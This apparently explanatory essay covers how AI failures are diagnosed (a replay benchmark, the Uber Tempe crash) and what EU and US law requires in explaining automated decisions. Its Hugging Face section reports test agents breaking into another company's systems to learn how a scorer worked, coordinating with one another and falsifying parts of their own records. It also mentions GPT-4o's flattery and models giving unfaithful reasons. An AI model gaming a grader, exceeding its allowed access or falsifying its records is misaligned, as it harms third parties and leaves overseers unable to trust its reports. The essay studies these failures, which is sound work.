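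*ReplayRCA* grades a diagnosis by whether it works. The agents do office jobs for a simulated online shop. They pay compensation for late deliveries, apply product recalls and record damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy next to the current one, two customers with the same name, or a memo with a dull title that changes the promised delivery dates. On the hardest level, some facts appear only in images, such as a handwritten delivery date. A program checks the final result, down to the cent for refunds. The test has five steps:

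1. A small agent fails a task repeatedly, and the researchers keep one of its runs. They ended up with 62 such runs, with 66 steps on average.
2. Another model reads the whole run. It knows that the agent failed but not why. It names one step and one action that the agent should have taken there instead.
3. A program restores the shop to its state just before that step. It does this by repeating every earlier action and checking that every result is identical.
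4. The program carries out the new action, and the original agent continues alone. The researchers repeat this five times.
5. As a control, they restart the agent five times from the same step with its original action.

The score, which they call causal repair, is

success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and in one of five with the old one, the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points. The runs with the old action serve as a control, which is needed because agents sometimes recover by luck. When the researchers picked steps at random and changed nothing, the agents still succeeded in 27.7 percent of the restarted runs.

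The researchers tested 13 models, which scored from 32.3 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 51.3 (xAI's Grok 4.7). The ranking means little, since no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The researchers also ran the Claude models below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's score rose to 47.4 when it ran at the highest. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model, possibly because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

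Diagnoses that other models agreed with tended to work better, but they did not always work. Canale and Soulis also graded each model by how often it chose the step that most of the others had chosen. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first for agreement, choosing the popular step in 87 percent of cases, but only eighth at repairing failures. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.43. Diagnoses at the popular step scored 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 for the others.

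In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It paid several refunds and then emailed the customer. The checking program flagged only the email. Nine models corrected the email, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one in five with the original email. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash instead identified the refund just before the email as the mistake and raised it from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five with the original refund, even though a wrong amount is a plausible reason for failing a compensation task.

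Repairing a failure is different from finding where it began. If an agent skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step could repair the run. Canale and Soulis accept either step as an answer because operators mostly want a correction that works. A court deciding who was at fault might care a great deal which mistake came first.

The method also doesn't show why the agent made the mistake. In 17 of the 33 failures on the hardest level, the agent never opened the images. Making it open one often repaired the run, but didn't explain why the agent hadn't opened any by itself.

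The method would be much harder to use on a real incident. The simulated shop always responds in the same way, and a program can restore it exactly. A bank can't take back a payment to see what would have happened otherwise, so it would need a working copy of its systems as they were that day. The results also come from a single simulation, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Individual diagnoses were unstable too, as GPT-6 Luna chose the same step in only 74 percent of cases when it diagnosed every failure a second time.

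### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), confirms that the experimental driving system was on at the time.

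The car had recorded what its system detected and how it classified it, so the investigators could reconstruct the last seconds:

- About 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019), the radar first detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle.
- The system then changed its classification several times. It never predicted that she would cross the car's path.
- At 1.2 seconds, as reported in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, it identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path. By then it was too late to brake safely.

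Fox News' *Dashcam catches the moment self-driving Uber hits pedestrian* quotes the investigators as saying the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour when the sensors first registered the pedestrian. At that speed, a car covers about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds and 23 metres in 1.2 seconds.

The logs showed that the sensors had detected her despite the dark, which ruled out the simplest explanation. The investigators could then compare what the system did with what its designers had planned for. They found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". They also found that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision, as WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports. People had made these design choices, so the investigators could identify them without looking inside a neural network.

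A log of classifications doesn't show why the system took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. To find out, investigators would have to run the recorded sensor data through the same software again, varying the data each time. The answer would be worth knowing, but a car that slows down for anything it can't identify would be safer, because it wouldn't depend on classifying the object correctly.

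Software was also only part of the explanation. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car, and WNYC reports that the police found she was watching an episode of *The Voice*.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they could exploit known software flaws, and OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI wrote a separate report, which METR didn't see before publication.

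The investigators had far more evidence than outsiders usually get. It included more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning text. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their test. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they hoped to find clues about this check at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

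This inference is more convincing than one based only on the agents' stated reasons. Reasoning text can leave out what influenced a model, but here it fits the agents' messages to one another, their earlier projects, and the fact that they already had the answers. Investigators could hardly have discovered the mistaken belief about the scorer without the reasoning text and the messages, because nothing in OpenAI's software corresponded to it.

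The investigators also tested how complete their evidence was. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Based on this sample, they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the message board. Many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that the collection recorded a little over 90 percent of what the agents did there.

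The investigators' first collection had been much less representative. It contained about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so it was bound to make agents look preoccupied with attacking. During a later visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack, and the investigators substantially revised their report.

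Several weaknesses remain, and METR is candid about them:

- The transcripts were too long for people to read, often millions of words or word fragments each. The investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that took some time to notice. One overlooked a large part of the data.
- GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators deliberately.
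- Some agents had falsified parts of their own records. METR found this in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments, but it might have missed better forgeries.
- OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

METR could also identify causes in OpenAI's test setup. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. A shared software service also let supposedly isolated agents notice one another. OpenAI can correct both problems without knowing anything about the models' weights.

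### Causes inside the model

Neither problem explains why these models responded to an impossible task by attacking another company instead of reporting that the task was impossible and stopping. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another, but that was also outside the investigation's scope.

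The investigators couldn't test such ideas by rerunning the model either. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and OpenAI had since deactivated it and restricted access to it. With access, the investigators could have given the same model only solvable tasks, or told it plainly how the scorer worked, and counted how often it still attacked.

The Decoder reports that METR treats finding the root cause as a separate kind of investigation. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. They would need deep access, and METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

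Full access to a model doesn't guarantee that investigators can explain its behavior. When OpenAI looked into GPT-4o's flattery, it had the weights, the training data and a record of every change, but it could offer only a tentative explanation. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the flattery. To test this directly, OpenAI would have to train a version of the model for every combination of changes, which means eight versions for just three changes.

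An operator can often prevent a repeat without knowing the cause inside the model. The advice firm could stop unauthorised transactions by tightening its policy checks. But if poisoned examples made the model favour the fraudulent product, every other firm that uses the same fine-tuned model has the same problem, and only the provider has the data needed to trace it.

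## What explanation does the law require, and does it require the code?

An applicant refused by a bank can't investigate it, so she depends on what the law requires it to tell her. European and American laws on automated decisions entitle her to the reasons for a decision but not to the source code. If anyone outside the company sees the code, it is usually a court or a regulator.

In the European Union, a person's main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. If a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

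Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in its introductory recitals, which aren't binding. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), one side held in 2017 that companies only had to describe a system's general logic. Selbst and Powles replied that the regulation's rights, taken together, required explanations in practice.

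### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked how the company had reached its assessment, and the dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), now the leading judgment on the right to an explanation.

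Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which could hardly be why the operator refused her. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was inadequate. The company added nothing, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that it had done enough. CK went to court again, and the court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed:

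- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to check whether the company's account was true.

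The Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the assessment worked and of its result. The company must explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which data it used and contest the decision. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A company can't avoid the duty because its system is complicated.

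The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the applicant the bank refused that she would have got the loan if she had owed €2,500 less.

This standard favours a usable explanation over a complete one. The expert's list would have let CK recalculate her score. A counterfactual tells her only about one change that would have helped, and it might leave out a factor she could have challenged, such as her sex. Bordt and colleagues showed that a lender often has many true counterfactuals to choose from.

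The words "actually applied" limit that choice because they legally require the explanation to be faithful. The Court said that if Dun & Bradstreet did calculate one profile for the operator and a different one for CK, it has to explain the difference. An invented explanation would break the law even if it was clear and sounded reasonable.

But CK can't detect an invented explanation without something to compare it with, and Dun & Bradstreet said that more information would reveal its trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data in such cases. The Court held that a country can't decide the matter in advance. The company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list.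 A judge might therefore study the formula to check an explanation, even though the formula wouldn't have been an adequate explanation for CK.

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR right doesn't cover every refusal that involves AI. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the rule on automated decisions doesn't apply if a bank employee turns down a loan on a system's recommendation and does more than rubber-stamp it.

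In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court largely rejected the argument that a credit agency only supplies a number and the lender makes the decision.

Applicants had to show that a lender had relied heavily on their credit score, which is difficult because the lender has the evidence. German courts disagreed about how much proof applicants needed. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a case in which the Bamberg Regional Court inferred the score's importance from banks' letters and from the fact that companies pay for scores.

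The courts also disagreed about what an agency has to reveal. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, required an agency to explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and rejected its claim to trade secrecy. Another German court let an agency keep the weights secret. According to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the administrative court in Wiesbaden held in November 2025 that SCHUFA had to explain the particular factors and weights behind the 85.96 percent score of a person whose loan application a lender had rejected.

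On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice partly settled what explanation the law requires. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores, and a court in Dresden had ordered it to disclose how it weighted the criteria. The federal court sent the cases back because the Dresden court hadn't checked whether the scores had led anyone to turn these people down. However, dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that claimants now only have to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company decided against them at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive.

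SCHUFA welcomed the ruling, but the court also found its 2023 answers inadequate. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* describes these answers as tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, with a reference to further information online. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) adds that the court had to apply the old law. A German law that takes effect on 20 November 2026 requires SCHUFA to explain its methods even to people who have not been turned down.

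Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), likewise holds that the GDPR right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions, including scores that play a decisive role in someone else's decision. Authorities can do more than order an explanation. In a case file that the privacy campaign group noyb (2025) put online, an authority found that a credit agency had told a man nothing about its automated decision-making. The authority banned the agency from calculating credit scores on him for automated decisions.

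### Newer rights in credit law and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws also give people a right to an explanation, and neither requires the decision to be fully automated.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences |
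| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A lender's credit check involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and human review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation bases a decision with such effects on a high-risk AI system, and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

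The credit directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to the blog essay *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that automated processing only has to be "involved", so a lender can't escape the duty to explain by having an employee approve each result. He concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because it gives way where another EU law already provides the right.

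Article 86 will therefore matter more in areas such as recruitment. It requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to explain the decision. An employer might tell a rejected candidate that software ranked 300 applications, that a manager read only the top 20, and that the candidate ranked 140th because she lacked a required certificate. This explanation covers the software's role and the main element of the decision without describing any calculation inside the model.

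The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Suppliers must document how they designed, trained and tested a system, and both suppliers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act lists purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but specifies their minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A hiring system's logs could therefore meet the general requirement and still lack information an investigator needs.

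These records are mainly for the organisations and the authorities, not the candidate. Market surveillance authorities can also demand a high-risk system's source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and have found tests and documents insufficient.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, so someone could argue that it already applies.

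### The firm that must explain and the supplier with the evidence

Employers usually buy their hiring software from a supplier, which may have built it on another company's model. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) observes that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Businesses often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, settings or retrieved documents that shaped the result.

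The AI Act requires suppliers to give deployers, such as employers, enough information to interpret a system's output. An employer can learn from general instructions that a rank of 140 out of 300 is low, but not why a particular candidate got that rank or whether the supplier changed the model the week before. To have that evidence, the employer has to sign a contract that requires version numbers, notice of changes and access to the logs before anyone complains.

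Six months is also a short time to keep logs for a legal dispute. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice. A company that deleted its logs after the legal minimum of six months could lose the evidence for its explanation long before a judge asked for it.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for turning down applicants long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a rejected applicant can get the specific, principal reasons. The lender has to name factors that it actually scored, even if the applicant won't see how they relate to repaying a loan. It can't say only that she failed to reach the required score.

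The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. Either way, the lender reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

The bank can use either method, but the two can give different reasons for a refusal. In the bank's formula (income − 2 × debt + 0.5), the refused applicant gets 3 points for income and −4 for debt. Suppose all applicants average 4 and −3, while those who just qualified average 3 and −3.5. Compared with all applicants, she is one point behind on each factor, so income and debt are equally important reasons. Compared with those who just qualified, she is behind only on debt.

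The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the notice can just list "debt". The lenient and strict lenders described earlier could send the same notice to an applicant with late payments and high debt, although paying off the debt would help her only with the lenient one. She would learn whether it would help from an explanation of the kind the Court of Justice suggested.

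The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule, issued two circulars on AI, in 2022 and 2023. The first stated that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The second warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form when the real one isn't listed. The circulars only interpret the law, so even if the bureau withdrew them, the Act and Regulation B would still require lenders to give applicants specific reasons.

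### Two secret scores in American courts

When an American government body uses a secret score, people can argue that this denies them due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedures. Two well-known cases on this argument had opposite results.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from the risk-scoring tool COMPAS, which rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the tool's developer kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

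The Wisconsin court did bar judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports to judges to include written warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority defendants.

The warnings are a weak remedy because a judge can't tell from them how much to discount a particular score. Checking the inputs doesn't fully protect defendants either. If Loomis had found a mistake in one of his answers, he couldn't have shown whether it changed his rating.

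In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), a school district had used secret scores to decide whether to keep teachers. The software company SAS calculated the scores from pupils' test results, and the district didn't check them. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores even with much more access to the code than any teacher had. Correcting a mistake in one teacher's score could also change other teachers' scores.

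A federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify. No court gave final judgment for the teachers, so *Houston* is weaker authority than *Loomis*.

The results differ partly because more depended on the score in Houston. Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence, while a low score alone could get a Houston teacher fired. The Houston judge also wrote that if a public body can't use a secret formula fairly, the remedy is to stop that use, without disclosing the trade secret.

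### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements, such as the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), limit a government's power to demand source code. Under USMCA's clause, which is typical, no member country may make a company from another member country hand over its source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using its software. The clause protects companies from governments that might pass their code to local competitors.

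Regulators and courts can still order a company to produce code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as they protect the code from unauthorised disclosure. An authority that suspects a foreign hiring tool of discrimination could therefore ask for its code.

Critics say the clause obstructs accountability because the exception covers only specific cases. A country that required inspection of every hiring tool's code before sale might break the agreement. Investigators may also need the code to find the fault that would justify an investigation. For example, the defect in New York's DNA software became known only after a judge let the defence's expert read the code.

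Defenders reply that governments can require explanations, documents, test results and access for testing without requiring code. This is mostly right for machine learning, because the code doesn't contain what a model learned, and under the Court of Justice's ruling a company can't satisfy an applicant by giving her the formula. The reply is weaker for conventional software, in which people wrote the decision rules. It's also unclear whether the clause covers a model's weights. Nobody wrote them as code, but a lawyer might argue that they are part of an algorithm.

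In October 2023 the US government withdrew its support for such a clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies. The withdrawal didn't change the USMCA, which the three governments were due to review jointly in July 2026.

### Do technical explanations meet these duties?

Companies often try to meet their legal duties with the methods engineers use, such as feature attributions. Górski argues that this can create a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the applicant learns nothing she can use. He cites earlier studies in which lawyers saw texts where highlighting marked the passages that had most influenced an AI system. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and arguments, and didn't know how to interpret the highlighting.

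Górski wants companies to justify their decisions instead. A bank that refuses credit would set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from these to the refusal. He compares the bank to a judge, who doesn't have to describe her brain activity but does have to give reasons, and can't just report that an expert witness recommended the result. Similarly, a bank shouldn't be able to rely on a credit agency's score without saying why it justifies a refusal.

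If a bank wrote its justification separately from the calculation, it could address whether the decision was right, which most explanations leave out. But the justification might not reflect how the decision was made. If the model refused an applicant because of her address, an employee could still write a sensible argument about her debts. Language models have produced similar accounts in tests, with plausible reasons that left out what had influenced them. The Court of Justice's "actually applied" standard would rule out such a justification, so a bank needs to know how its system reached a result before it can defend it.

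The SmarterArticles essay describes further research from 2026 with similar conclusions. One systematic review found that most academic work meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. Three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. That is a serious limitation for a right meant mainly to let people contest decisions, but some explanations can still help. An applicant who learns that the bank used a debt she has already repaid can prove the mistake without understanding the model.

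Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) raise a different objection in *Reclaiming transparency*. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see original material, from communication, in which an organisation describes material it keeps hidden. Explanations are communication in this sense, so the organisation controls what outsiders are told, and outsiders can't check it. They were writing about a draft of the AI Act that did not yet include Article 86, and feared that lawmakers would accept explanations as a substitute for disclosure.

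CK's case supports their concern, since she received a score that contradicted the reason she was refused. Busuioc and colleagues accept that disclosure isn't enough and that most people couldn't interpret raw material on their own. But journalists, researchers and lawyers could interpret it for them.

### Giving different information to different people

If applicants need reasons and overseers need evidence, the law can give each group something different. *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) develops this idea. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has interests of their own. The paper treats organisations that make automated decisions as agents of the public. These organisations may claim secrecy to protect an invention or to stop people from gaming the system, but also to hide a bad or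 biased model. Courts and regulators should therefore treat such claims as open to challenge.

They define gaming as getting a good result one doesn't deserve. An applicant who pays off her debt after learning that it counts against her isn't gaming, because she has become a better borrower.

One version of Cofone and Strandburg's proposal would make error rates public and reveal the code only to regulators. Publishing error rates doesn't reveal how a model works, and organisations can measure them even for a model that nobody understands. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 10 percent of reliable borrowers in one group and 25 percent in another. For Cofone and Strandburg, this gap would create a rebuttable presumption that the lender must disclose more, such as which inputs it uses or what its training data are like.

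*Beyond the “Black Box”* (Tschider, 2021) also proposes disclosing more about the system and less about the algorithm. Tschider argues that companies that keep an algorithm secret should still disclose how they chose the data, trained the model and designed the system, and should allow black-box testing. She goes too far in suggesting that explanations of complex models soon go out of date because the models keep learning. Developers can freeze a model's weights, and a bank that records which version it used can explain a past decision even after replacing the model.

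Graded disclosure is an alternative to publishing everything or nothing. It also fits the Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets, in which a judge or an authority can see material that the applicant can't. But to check an individual decision, a regulator would need the model's weights, settings and logs as well as its code, and technical staff who can use them.

Error rates are also harder to measure for loans than for many other decisions, because a lender doesn't find out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. To estimate that, it would have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse, or find out whether refused applicants repaid other lenders. A lender that published its error rate would therefore need to explain it, including how it estimated the missing results.
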